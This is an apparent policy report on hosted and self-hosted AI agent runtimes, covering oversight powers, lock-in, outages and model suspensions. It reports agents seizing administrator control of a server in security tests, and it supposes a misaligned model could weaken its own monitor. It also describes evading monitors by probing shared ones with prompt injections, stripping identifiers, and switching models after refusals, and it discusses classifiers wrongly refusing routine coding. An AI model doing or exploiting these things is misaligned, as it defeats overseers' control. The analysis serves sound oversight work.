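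Neither Vonk nor Cornelißen reports that Anthropic uses the identifiers for safety monitoring. Vonk worked from the documentation and didn't run the beta, so he couldn't measure what the server sends. A customer who wanted to hide the link between requests could probably strip out the identifiers with its own gateway, so they are most useful for monitoring honest customers whose agents go wrong.

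### When a safety classifier refuses

Anthropic's safety classifiers can decline a request from a self-hosted agent. By default, the customer's server then accepts an answer from another Claude model chosen by Anthropic, which may be less capable. The customer is not notified of the switch, and Vonk found that it shows up only when someone reads the session back. The customer can turn this fallback off.

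Suppose a library's security fix broke the build, and the agent reads a detailed description of the flaw. A classifier might mistake this for an attempt to write an attack. If the fallback is on, a weaker model may write the repair, and the programmer who reviews it in the morning won't know unless they check the log. If the fallback is off, the refusal may end the job and leave the build broken.

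The fallback lets Anthropic withhold its strongest model without stopping a lot of harmless work. It is weaker than a refusal against a real attacker, who still gets an answer unless the second model also declines.

Whoever runs the harness decides what happens after a plain refusal. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, its model-testing software Inspect treats a refusal like any other model output by default. The agent then tries again or stops, depending on the settings, and the person running the test can choose to get an error message instead. An operator could also send the refused request to a different company's model. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes a harness that moves to the next model on the operator's list when the first is missing or retired, and an operator could write a similar rule for refusals.

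### Through a cloud provider

If customers instead reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the self-hosted server makes no connection to Anthropic and doesn't send the three identifiers. The default fallback also applies only to Anthropic's own API. The cloud company receives the requests, so what Anthropic can observe depends on its agreement with that company. Under June's 30-day retention rule, for example, the stored text stayed with the cloud company.

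On 2 December 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced two services that go further. The first, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, is Anthropic's agent platform run by Amazon, available in preview. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that Amazon stores the agent's memory and session history, while its tools and code stay in the customer's Amazon account. According to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026), Amazon doesn't share the data with Anthropic, and Amazon's staff can't read the sessions.

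This runtime is hosted, so customers don't have to run a server, but the developer isn't the host. If Amazon's description is accurate, nobody at either company can read a suspicious session. Automated checks could still run on the session, and the customer could investigate it.

The second service, which Amazon calls an AI Factory, runs the model in the customer's building. The customer provides space and electricity, and Amazon installs and operates the chips, storage and software. Amazon says its new security hardware, Nitro v7, prevents anyone, including Amazon's staff and the model suppliers, from accessing the customer's data. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that this isolation was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise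 AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also becoming available in AI Factories.

Customers still depend on both Anthropic and Amazon. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claude on-premises* that Amazon operates the equipment and that the two suppliers decide which models to offer in which countries. He found no independent test of the claim that nobody can access the data, and no description of a version that works without a network connection. Anthropic and Amazon could presumably still stop serving a customer who misused Claude, but Anthropic wouldn't see the misuse, so somebody else would have to report it.

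### What survives each step

The table shows what the developer could do at each step, whether or not it chooses to.

| Arrangement | See | Refuse | Pause | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hosts everything (April) | Requests, results and activity in the sandbox | Yes | Yes | File changes, if it kept a copy |
| Customer hosts the sandbox (May) | Requests and reported results | Yes | Between steps | No |
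| Customer hosts Claude Code sessions (August) | The conversation and its stored transcript | Yes, through the model | By withholding the next reply | No |
| Customer hosts all but the model and uses Anthropic's API (November) | Requests, reported results and identifiers | Yes, through the model | By withholding the next reply | No |
| The same, but through a cloud company | Whatever the cloud company shares | Through the model's training, or filters the cloud company runs | Only with the cloud company's help | No |
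| Claude runs in an AI Factory (December) | No prompts or replies | Through the model's training, or filters built into the service | No sign that it can | No |
| Customer runs an open-weight model | Nothing | Only through training that the customer hasn't removed | No | No |

A tunnel alone leaves Anthropic in the position of the first row, except that it can't see inside the customer's private MCP servers.

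The customer gains most of the powers that Anthropic loses, but has to set them up, for example by copying files beforehand and having someone watch the sessions.

A developer can also make access to the model conditional on good practice. COINTURK's *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım* reports that Anthropic may suspend customers who store their own monitoring records and leave an alert unanswered for seven days. COINTURK is a cryptocurrency news site, so this needs confirmation. A developer could set similar conditions for self-hosted agents, such as running a recent version of the server and giving each session its own container. The developer would have to rely on audits or the customer's word to know whether the customer met them.

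### Leaving the developer's platform altogether

An operator can also build or download a harness instead of using the developer's agent software. If the operator keeps using the developer's API, the developer can still refuse requests, but it loses the identifiers and safer defaults that its own server provides.

Such a harness often makes it easy to change models. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* describes Hermes Agent, which lets the operator switch with a single command between models from several companies or to one running on the operator's own hardware. If Anthropic refuses a task, the operator can try a less restrictive developer's model within minutes, and Anthropic won't find out whether the second company agreed. Anthropic's refusal limits the operator most when its model is much better at the task than the alternatives, or when other developers refuse the same things.

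With an open-weight model, no developer receives the requests. The model may still refuse harmful tasks because of its training, but the customer can retrain it to refuse less. Careful companies also have good reasons to choose open models. Cornelißen recommends them to companies that need to keep working if a supplier cuts them off, and Infobae, again citing TechCrunch, reports that more and more companies are adopting them.

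Many of these companies will rent the hardware. Cornelißen mentions that Hetzner, a German hosting company, now offers open models through an API. Such a host receives the requests in the developer's place and could run some of the same checks. The earlier suggestion that cloud companies watch for very large deployments would also apply here.

Customers who switch to an open-weight model may lose some capability if the best open models trail the best closed ones. The size of that gap changes with every major release, and it determines how long a developer's controls can keep a new capability from careless or malicious users. If an open model gains the same capability a few months after a closed one, the controls will have given other organisations those months to fix their security flaws.

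### How many agents could hosting reach?

No developer appears to have published the share of agents that run in hosted runtimes. Anthropic's and Amazon's announcements name customers but don't give the number of agents. A developer could count the sessions it hosts but not the agents that run on other companies' models.

The most relevant evidence predates the products of 2026. Most of Pan and colleagues' case-study teams had built their own harness, while almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from three developers. These small samples suggest that, at the end of 2025, controls in the model API could have reached far more agents than controls in a hosted runtime.

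The share of agents also isn't the same as the share of harm. Suppose that 5% of agents are dangerous and cause half of all the harm, and that 60% of the other agents run in hosted runtimes. The table shows how much it matters where the dangerous agents run. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Dangerous agents that are hosted | All agents that are hosted | Harm that comes from hosted agents |
|---|---|---|
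| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 61% | 70% |

From the first row to the last, the number of hosted agents barely changes, but the harm within reach of the host's controls nearly doubles. A developer that reported only how many agents it hosts would not capture this increase.

### Do the riskiest customers leave first?

A hosting strategy may lose the agents that most need watching, because the most sensitive or least careful deployments may move out first. The evidence supports the part about sensitive deployments. At each step, Anthropic gave compliance or access to internal systems as a reason to self-host, and it linked the November version to agents with a great deal of access. Amazon named three organisations in December: Akbank, a Turkish bank that has to keep its systems and data in Turkey; Forlex, a software supplier to Brazilian law firms, which have duties of confidentiality;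 and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company.

It isn't clear that any of the three has left a hosted runtime, or ever used one. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Akbank as already using the service, but Infobae reports only that Akbank wants to use it and that Petrobras is still exploring the idea. Suppliers also choose which customers to name, and a respectable bank is better publicity than a company with poor security.

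Customers with sensitive data may run agents more safely than average, even without the developer's monitoring. A bank that must keep its records in the country, for example, probably has security staff and answers to a regulator. But a mistake by the bank's agents could do more damage, since they can reach payment systems and customers' accounts. The developer also loses the chance to notice faults in its model during some of the model's most demanding work.

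Careless operators probably won't be the first to leave the hosted service for Anthropic's own self-hosting products. The November version requires an Anthropic account team, a database and people to maintain the server, and an AI Factory requires a data centre. A company that won't make the effort to write a list of permitted addresses is unlikely to take on either, since the hosted service is an easier way to get an agent quickly.

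Careless operators can avoid the developer's runtime without buying a self-hosting product. In an afternoon, they can install a free harness on a laptop, connect it to a model and give it their passwords. Fraudsters can do the same, and have a reason to prefer an open-weight model that sends no usage data to anyone. These operators may never have used a hosted runtime, so counting the customers who leave would miss them.

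Anthropic could measure part of the problem by using the identifiers to count self-hosted sessions on its API. It could then compare the classifier refusal rate for those sessions with the rate for hosted ones. A higher rate among self-hosted agents would suggest that riskier work was moving to self-hosting, although security firms with legitimate reasons to self-host could also raise it. The comparison would leave out customers who use Claude through a cloud company and anyone who has switched to another model.

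## How hard is it to leave a hosted runtime?

A customer can stop a hosted agent in minutes, but getting an equally good agent running somewhere else takes much longer. The customer has to replace the history and memory that the agent has built up on the host's servers, then test the agent again with a different harness. Self-hosting the developer's own software avoids some of this work but leaves the agent dependent on the developer's model. The runtime fee adds little to the difficulty of leaving, because Anthropic's fee is a small part of the bill for most of its models and OpenAI doesn't charge one.

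### What a customer has to move

Developers build their harnesses around their own models. OpenAI describes the harness in its kit as "built correctly for OpenAI models", and Anthropic calls Managed Agents "purpose-built for Claude". In Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, the hosted harness raised the success rate by up to 10 points over a standard loop. OpenAI quotes a customer, Ciridae, whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. These are sellers' figures, but if they are roughly right, a customer who leaves will probably lose some performance until it has adjusted a new harness. The software company could estimate the loss by replaying a few dozen old build failures on the new platform and checking how many the agent still fixes.

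Copying a session's history is easier than resuming the session elsewhere. OpenAI's customers can list what happened in a session, and since 2 October 2026 they have been able to retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn of the main agent, which is enough for an audit. To continue a half-finished task, a new harness also needs the context the old one was using. On long sessions, OpenAI's harness replaces earlier material with a summary. *Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026) points out that Codex encrypts this summary, so it works only with OpenAI's services. Another model could write a new summary from the transcript, though it might keep different details.

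An agent's long-term memory can be easier to move. On Anthropic's platform, each session starts without memory of earlier ones unless the customer attaches a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent can read and edit. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, customers can read and export these files through the API. A store holds at most 2,000 files of 100 kB each, so a short script could copy all of it. Another model may not use Claude's notes as well as Claude does. Anthropic also warns that a prompt injection can plant false memories that the agent relies on in later sessions, so a customer who copies the files without checking them could carry the attack to the new host.

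Customers can move only part of an agent's definition to another platform. Anthropic's *Migration* explains that customers keep control of the instructions and of custom tools, which they describe in JSON Schema, a common format. Both are plain text that works elsewhere with small changes. Approval settings and network rules are harder to transfer because each platform has its own. For example, customers can't transfer Anthropic's "auto" setting, because Anthropic's server makes the approval decisions. The safety settings may therefore need more rewriting than the agent's instructions.

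Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a guide for customers switching from the other's SDK. Anthropic's *Migrating from OpenAI Agents SDK* says that customers won't have to rewrite their business logic. OpenAI warns customers that Anthropic's harness runs inside the sandbox, while its own runs outside the sandbox and keeps secrets and approvals there. These guides cover harnesses that customers run themselves, but a customer leaving a hosted runtime also has to retrieve its sessions and memory from the host.

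Customers should replace their credentials instead of exporting them, because the old host may still have copies. Replacing them is quick for an agent with two tokens, like the build-repair agent, but slower for a service with thousands of end users, who may each have to reconnect their accounts.

When an organization switches platforms, its staff have to learn the new platform's controls. Someone used to Anthropic's vaults might forget that deleting a credential at OpenAI doesn't cut off running sessions. Staff need to practise stopping an agent on the new platform before they give the agent access to anything important.

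### Runtime fees and the cost of rebuilding

Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour while a session is running. Time spent waiting for a person's approval is free. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The table applies Anthropic's list prices for other models to the same session.

| Model | Tokens | Runtime fee | Total | Fee as share of total |
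|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.00 | $0.08 | $1.08 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.58 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with 40,000 input tokens cached | $0.348 | $0.08 | $0.428 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.25 | $0.08 | $0.33 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0125 | $0.08 | $0.0925 | 86% |

Cached tokens are text that the service has recently processed and charges less to read again. The fee matters most for the cheapest model. An agent that makes many calls in an hour may use far more tokens than this, because it resends its growing history with each call. The fee would then be a smaller share of the total cost.

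If the build-repair agent runs for an hour every night, the fee comes to $29.20 a year. Rebuilding the agent elsewhere would cost $8,000 if it took an engineer 80 hours at an assumed $100 an hour. That would pay for 100,000 session-hours, or about 274 years of nightly jobs. A company that runs 1,000 session-hours a day would recover the cost in 100 days if it saved the whole fee, but it probably wouldn't, since it would still need sandboxes. If those cost $0.05 an hour, which is what Anthropic charges for extra containers in its separate code execution tool, recovering the cost would take about 267 days.

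The fee therefore gives most customers little reason to leave, and those who do leave stop paying it. OpenAI charges no additional fee for the Agents API, only for tokens, tools and any hosted sandbox.

Stored state can be a much larger barrier. Chase describes an email assistant that somebody accidentally deleted after he had used it for months. He created a new one from the same template, but had to teach it his preferences and tone again. If 10,000 users each spent ten minutes retraining their assistants, it would take them almost 1,700 hours, and the operator's engineers couldn't do it for them. If the operator can export the memory as readable text, users avoid most of that work. Moving the build-repair agent would lose little either way, because the code it works on stays on the company's git host. For agents like this, rebuilding and testing are a bigger barrier than losing the stored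 state.

### OpenAI's retirement of the Assistants API

The Assistants API, OpenAI's early service for building agents, stored their instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026, a year after announcing that it would (OpenAI, 2025). Moving to Microsoft's version of the service would not have helped, because Microsoft planned to retire it on the same day, according to a notice quoted in an AI-generated answer on Microsoft Learn (2026).

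OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains what customers had to change.

| Old component | Replacement | Work for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: model, instructions and tools | Prompt | Recreate it in OpenAI's dashboard |
| Thread: stored messages | Conversation | Copy the messages into a new format |
| Run: the agent working on a thread | Response | Rewrite the code that starts the work, and manage the tool loop |
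| Run step: the record of an action | Item | Rewrite any code that reads these records |

Some of the migration work was routine. *Migrating from the Assistants API to the Responses API with Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists five kinds of change that OpenAI's coding agent handles well, and leaves changes in architecture to human judgement. Coding agents may make future moves easier too, but they can't recover data that the customer no longer has.

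OpenAI promised a guide that would let customers "preserve all their data", according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*. It later declined to provide an automated tool for moving threads, though the guide included sample code. The API call that fetched old messages no longer works now that the Assistants API has shut down. OpenAI tells customers to use the messages their own applications stored, which doesn't help anyone who relied on OpenAI to store them.

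Customers who followed the guide then faced a second move. On 3 June 2026, before the first deadline had passed, OpenAI announced that it would also retire reusable prompts, on 30 November. It now recommends that customers keep their prompts in their own application code. Some had objected to prompts from the start. One programmer, whose application created assistants automatically, complained on OpenAI's forum that people could create prompts only by hand in the dashboard.

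OpenAI set the same November date for Agent Builder, its visual tool for designing agents. Customers can export their designs as code, but OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* doesn't guarantee that every behaviour will transfer unchanged.

OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire the Assistants API, longer than the six-month minimum it publishes for most generally available models. Its published minimums don't cover features such as a hosted runtime. The Assistants API never left beta, and Claude Managed Agents and the Agents API launched as betas. A customer that builds on them should keep its own copies of instructions, transcripts and memory from the first day.

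### Who owns an agent's memory?

Chase runs LangChain, a company that makes open-source agent frameworks and sells hosting for them. He argues that whoever owns the harness owns the memory, because the harness decides what an agent stores, what it drops and how it uses the rest. He describes three degrees of dependence:

- The customer runs its own agent, but the developer's API stores the conversation, so another model can't resume it.
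- The customer runs a closed harness, which may leave files on the customer's machine that no other harness knows how to use.
- The developer keeps the whole harness and the long-term memory behind an API. Chase considers this the worst case and gives Claude Managed Agents as an example.

His claim that customers in the third case have no ownership or visibility is too strong for Anthropic's current product. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that customers can export and manage independently. But the harness that determines how those files are used stays at Anthropic, and he is right that having the files isn't the same as having an agent that uses them well.

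Chase also has a product to sell. Ramesh, a blogger, replies that LangChain owns all the frameworks under its open harness, Deep Agents, so customers could come to depend on LangChain instead. If LangChain changed its terms, they would still have the source code, but somebody would have to maintain it.

Both platforms support MCP, so a company that has built an MCP server for its ticket tracker can connect it to a new harness without rewriting the server. But MCP doesn't transfer the credentials, the approval rules or anything the agent remembers about the tickets.

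OpenAI also points out that the Codex harness is open source, so a customer could run it themselves and keep much of their agent's behaviour. According to rickhigh, a Substack commentator, some of the benefit comes from outside that code. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings on its paid API. Customers who left the hosted runtime could presumably still use those settings, but not if they also switched to another company's model. daily.dev's *OpenAI Upgrades Its Agents SDK With Sandboxing and a New Model Harness* reports that OpenAI's separate Agents SDK works with more than 100 models, though OpenAI designed its harness for its own models.

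The sandbox is the easiest part to replace. *Now available* (Stolarz, 2026) describes a service from the infrastructure company Depot that runs sandboxes for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Devin. A customer could switch agents and keep using Depot. With Claude Managed Agents, however, Anthropic still runs the agent loop, so a customer who changes sandbox suppliers still depends on Anthropic.

Rivals can also copy a host's format. Durable Sessions' *Migrate from Anthropic Managed Agents* claims customers can switch to its session storage by changing a web address and two headers. This is a small vendor's claim about its own product, and it covers only stored sessions. But if several hosts accepted the same format, customers could move their histories without converting them.

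### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives customers in the EU a right to switch between providers of "data processing services", wherever the provider is based. A hosted sandbox fits the definition well, since it covers on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. A hosted harness is probably covered too, because the Act includes software that a provider runs in the cloud, but regulators and courts may have to decide where the service ends and the AI model begins.

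If the Act applies, a provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

The provider must hand over the customer's inputs and outputs, and the data generated by their use of the service, except for trade secrets and other protected material. Transcripts and memory files probably qualify. Whether an encrypted summary qualifies is less clear, because it contains the customer's information in a form that only OpenAI can use, and OpenAI might argue that the contents would reveal how its harness works.

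The Act wouldn't require Anthropic to make an agent work equally well elsewhere. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help customers get comparable results with a new supplier. Other providers have to offer open interfaces and export the data.

It is also unsettled how far the switching rules exempt test versions, meaning non-production versions that a provider offers for a limited time for testing and evaluation. A host might claim this exemption for a public beta, but the argument looks weak when companies already pay for the product and use it for real work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services and smaller providers.

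### Does lock-in make agents safer?

Lock-in keeps agents where the host can monitor and stop them. A careless operator who finds moving too much trouble will keep the isolated sandbox and session log that came with the service. But lock-in is strongest for established businesses with years of stored history. A fraudster starting a new scam has no history to lose, so lock-in does little to control the most dangerous agents.

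Difficulty leaving also weakens customers' ability to punish a host that runs agents badly. After the breaches of 2026, a customer might reasonably have wanted to move its agents to a developer with better monitoring. If the move costs more than the customer expects to lose by staying, the host keeps the business and has less reason to improve. This matters more because customers can't inspect most of the host's monitoring, so leaving is one of the few ways they can respond to a failure.

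Customers can also leave a host because its controls are strict. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and offered an alternative within three months. If a control mainly protects people other than the customer, customers may see only its drawbacks and move to a host without it. Some lock-in makes it easier for a responsible host to keep such controls, but it also makes it easier for a negligent host to neglect them.

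Moving can weaken controls. When OpenAI retired the Assistants API, it told customers that their own code would now manage the tool loop, retries and what to drop from the history. Customers who met the August deadline had to write or adopt that code, possibly in a hurry and without the checks a host could have supplied. OpenAI opened the Agents API, which hosts the harness again, 15 days after the shutdown.

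Portable safety rules would make moves less risky. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a standard record for each important action, showing who authorised it, what evidence supports it and whether the approval could have stopped it. The last detail matters because one runtime may wait for approval while another only reports the action afterwards. Wang tested the idea on 96 sequences of actions, expanded from 24 cases, using his own implementation, so it is far from an industry standard. Until one exists, customers can test their rules by hand. For example, before the software company gives a new runtime any real credentials, it could have the agent try to merge its own change and check that the runtime blocks it.

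## What risks arise when many agents depend on one host?

A host's mistakes can affect all its customers at once, whereas an operator that runs its own agents badly mostly harms itself and the people it deals with. Customers who find it hard to leave a host have to live with its mistakes. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that running agents' reasoning centrally reduces availability and privacy and concentrates authority. Several outages disrupted hosted agents in 2026, and one government order cut off all users of a leading model. A break-in at a host, or political control over what agents may do, could cause much greater damage, but there is less evidence about either.

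### Outages

The table lists five disruptions from the second half of 2026. Some were partial, so part of the traffic still got through.

| Date | Services affected | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and Codex | 3 hours |
| 28 August | Claude Cowork and Claude Code on the web | 3 hours |
| 29 September | Claude's apps and API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | 1 hour |
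| 13 November | Claude's apps and API, Claude Code and Claude Managed Agents | 2.5 hours |
| 25 November | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex Cloud | 4 hours |

The July outage was OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*. A fault at a cloud provider that Anthropic relies on caused the August outage, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that some sessions disconnected mid-task. Anthropic's November outage was its second that day, after two hours of sign-in problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) reports that the Codex outage lasted almost 26 hours, but that figure includes a separate fault in code reviews and pull request merges that began after the main errors had cleared.

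The model API was also failing during three of these disruptions (25 July, 29 September and 13 November), so a customer running its own harness would have had trouble too. The other two affected hosted products, and the API wasn't among the services listed, so that customer could probably have kept working.

An outage can also disable the controls. On 29 September many users couldn't sign in, and Anthropic's console was among the affected services. Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised people who were signed in not to sign out, and warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved. A customer whose agent was misbehaving then might have been unable to interrupt it through Anthropic, and might have been left with an incomplete record. The customer could still have revoked the agent's tokens at the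 outside services.

An outage at a shared host stops every customer's agents at once, even though each customer may have no more downtime than if it ran its own. Suppose 10,000 companies' agents are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the companies run their own agents and the failures are independent, about ten companies are down at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If they all use one host, usually none is down, but for nine hours a year all 10,000 are. Ten companies can borrow staff or hire help to do the agents' work by hand, but 10,000 can't all do so on the same afternoon. When the host recovers, thousands of agents may also retry their delayed jobs at once and overload the services they use.

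### Faulty updates and shared blind spots

Central updates let a developer protect every customer within a day, but they spread mistakes equally fast. In June 2026 Anthropic added a new safety classifier to its Claude Fable 5 model to block a newly found way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The build-repair agent does that kind of work. An operator with a single agent might see one more failed job a month and never connect it with the update, while the developer could see refusals rise across thousands of customers and correct the classifier.

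Developers also change the model an agent runs on. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. The customer's code would keep working, but the answers, speed and cost would change. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't reroute requests for the models it is retiring on 11 December, so agents that still request GPT-5 or o3 will get an error. An error is more disruptive than a silent switch, but it is probably safer for an agent that can move money, because after a switch the agent keeps its permissions even though nobody at the customer's company has tested the new model.

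The usual way to limit the damage from a faulty update is to release it in stages, for example to 1% of customers on the first day and to everyone a week later. This works well for new features. But if the update is a fix for an attack already under way, a staged release leaves 99% of customers exposed on the first day, so the host has to judge each time whether the attack or a faulty fix is the greater danger.

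A blind spot in a shared monitor is harder to notice than a faulty update because nothing breaks. An attacker can also find it by opening an account with the host and trying prompt injections against their own agent until one gets past the monitor. They can then use that injection against every other customer. If 1,000 operators had different monitors, the same injection would probably fail against many of them, and the attacker couldn't easily test it beforehand.

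Adding a second monitor helps less than its error rate suggests if it tends to miss the same things as the first. In Anthropic's comparison of people with auto mode, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The old and new classifiers that Apollo Research tested also tended to miss the same attacks.

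Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. A host adding a second monitor should therefore choose one that is less likely to share the first one's errors, meaning one built by somebody else, preferably on another developer's model. An operator's own fixed rules help for the same reason. A rule that lets the build-repair agent contact only two addresses is crude, but an outside attacker can't test attacks against it beforehand.

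### Break-ins at the host

A host holds many customers' passwords, connections to their internal systems, and detailed records of their work. A thief who breaks into the host might get every customer's secrets, more than they would get by breaking into a single operator.

Hosts can employ better security staff than most of their customers, so hosting may still reduce the number of operators whose credentials are stolen. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 1,000 operators has a 2% chance per year of losing its agents' credentials, while a host serving all of them has a 0.1% chance of losing all of their credentials. About 20 operators a year would lose credentials if they hosted their own agents, compared with an average of one if they shared the host. But with the shared host, there is a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 lose their credentials together. That estimate may also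 be too optimistic, since a target worth 1,000 times as much will attract more capable attackers.

The vaults and proxies that keep credentials out of the sandbox protect against a hijacked agent, but they do little if the attacker controls the proxy. Reviewers have disclosed weaknesses in a hosted sandbox's network limits, though the protections they tested mostly held.

The attacker could also be one of the developer's own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server during security tests. An agent with the same control over a server that handles customers' sessions could read the customers' credentials or weaken the monitor meant to catch it. This complicates the safety argument for hosting, because a developer that uses a possibly misaligned model to write, test or monitor its hosting software is relying on that model for its safeguards to work.

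A host can limit the damage by restricting each employee and agent to a few customers' vaults and requiring a second person to approve changes to the monitor. Customers can use tokens that expire within hours and grant few permissions. A thief who stole the build-repair agent's token could then open change requests for one night, and a programmer would still have to accept them. Companies with the most to lose can keep the credential store on their own machines, which Anthropic's self-hosted version has allowed since November.

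### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both, which required Anthropic to deny them to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

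The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, reporting that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities.

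The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

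Hosting the runtime elsewhere wouldn't have helped, because the order applied to the model. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, and they got it back later than customers on Anthropic's own platform. An operator could switch to an older Claude model, which the order didn't cover, or to another developer's model. Companies outside the United States have more reason to plan for such a loss than American ones, since the order was aimed at foreigners.

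One remedy would be an agreed standard for when a flaw justifies a shutdown. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
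- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the June flaw would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. But the draft doesn't bind any government, and a developer scoring flaws in its own model has an incentive to give them low scores. The standard would have little authority unless an outside body did the scoring.

### OpenAI and Cursor

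A developer can also choose to withdraw a model. Cursor is a popular coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI was not confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor future models such as Astra.

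OpenAI presented this partly as a safety measure, since it had to make sure that customers used Astra within its terms. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (IDC, 2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete. Both motives could be real, and an outsider can't easily separate them. Any host that cuts off a rival on safety grounds will face the same suspicion.

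OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that brings Astra to the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal adds protections on how others may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Even after a cutoff, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying for their own API keys.

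Cursor had 76 days' notice, a custom contract, and an owner large enough to negotiate. A small company on standard terms may have none of these. Cursor also bought nothing from OpenAI except models, and it ran its own product. If a host cuts off a customer whose agents it runs, the customer loses the harness along with the model, and possibly the session logs and memory. Contracts could reduce this danger by requiring a minimum notice period, a written reason, a right of appeal, and guaranteed time to export data, even after a suspension. In an emergency, the host could stop the agents at once but leave the customer's records readable.

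### Who decides what agents may do?

The political worry is that a few hosts could set rules for a large share of society's work. If agents come to handle most routine office work, the three developers whose models run most prominent agents could decide which tasks are automated. A government could then impose its wishes by pressing those three companies instead of passing a law that binds thousands of operators. In 2024, Chan and colleagues raised a similar worry about central checks.

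The Fable 5 order shows that a single directive can remove a model from every user in the world, including Americans it wasn't aimed at. That case was public, but The Next Web points out that most disputes over export controls happen quietly. A quieter intervention might be a small change to the rules a host's automatic reviewer uses to refuse actions. For example, agents might begin to refuse when journalists asked them to file requests for government records. Each customer would receive an error message and might take it for a technical fault. Only the host would have the data to show that the refusals followed a pattern.

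A host's records could also be useful to governments. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity seems reasonable for cyberattacks, but some governments might define "malicious" to include organising a protest.

The main reply to these concerns is that operators can change developers, run their own harness, or use an open-weight model that no company can switch off. These options limit a host's power even over customers who stay, because a host that refuses too much will lose business. Anthropic's test results partly support this reply, since weaker models matched Fable 5 on the one task that triggered the order.

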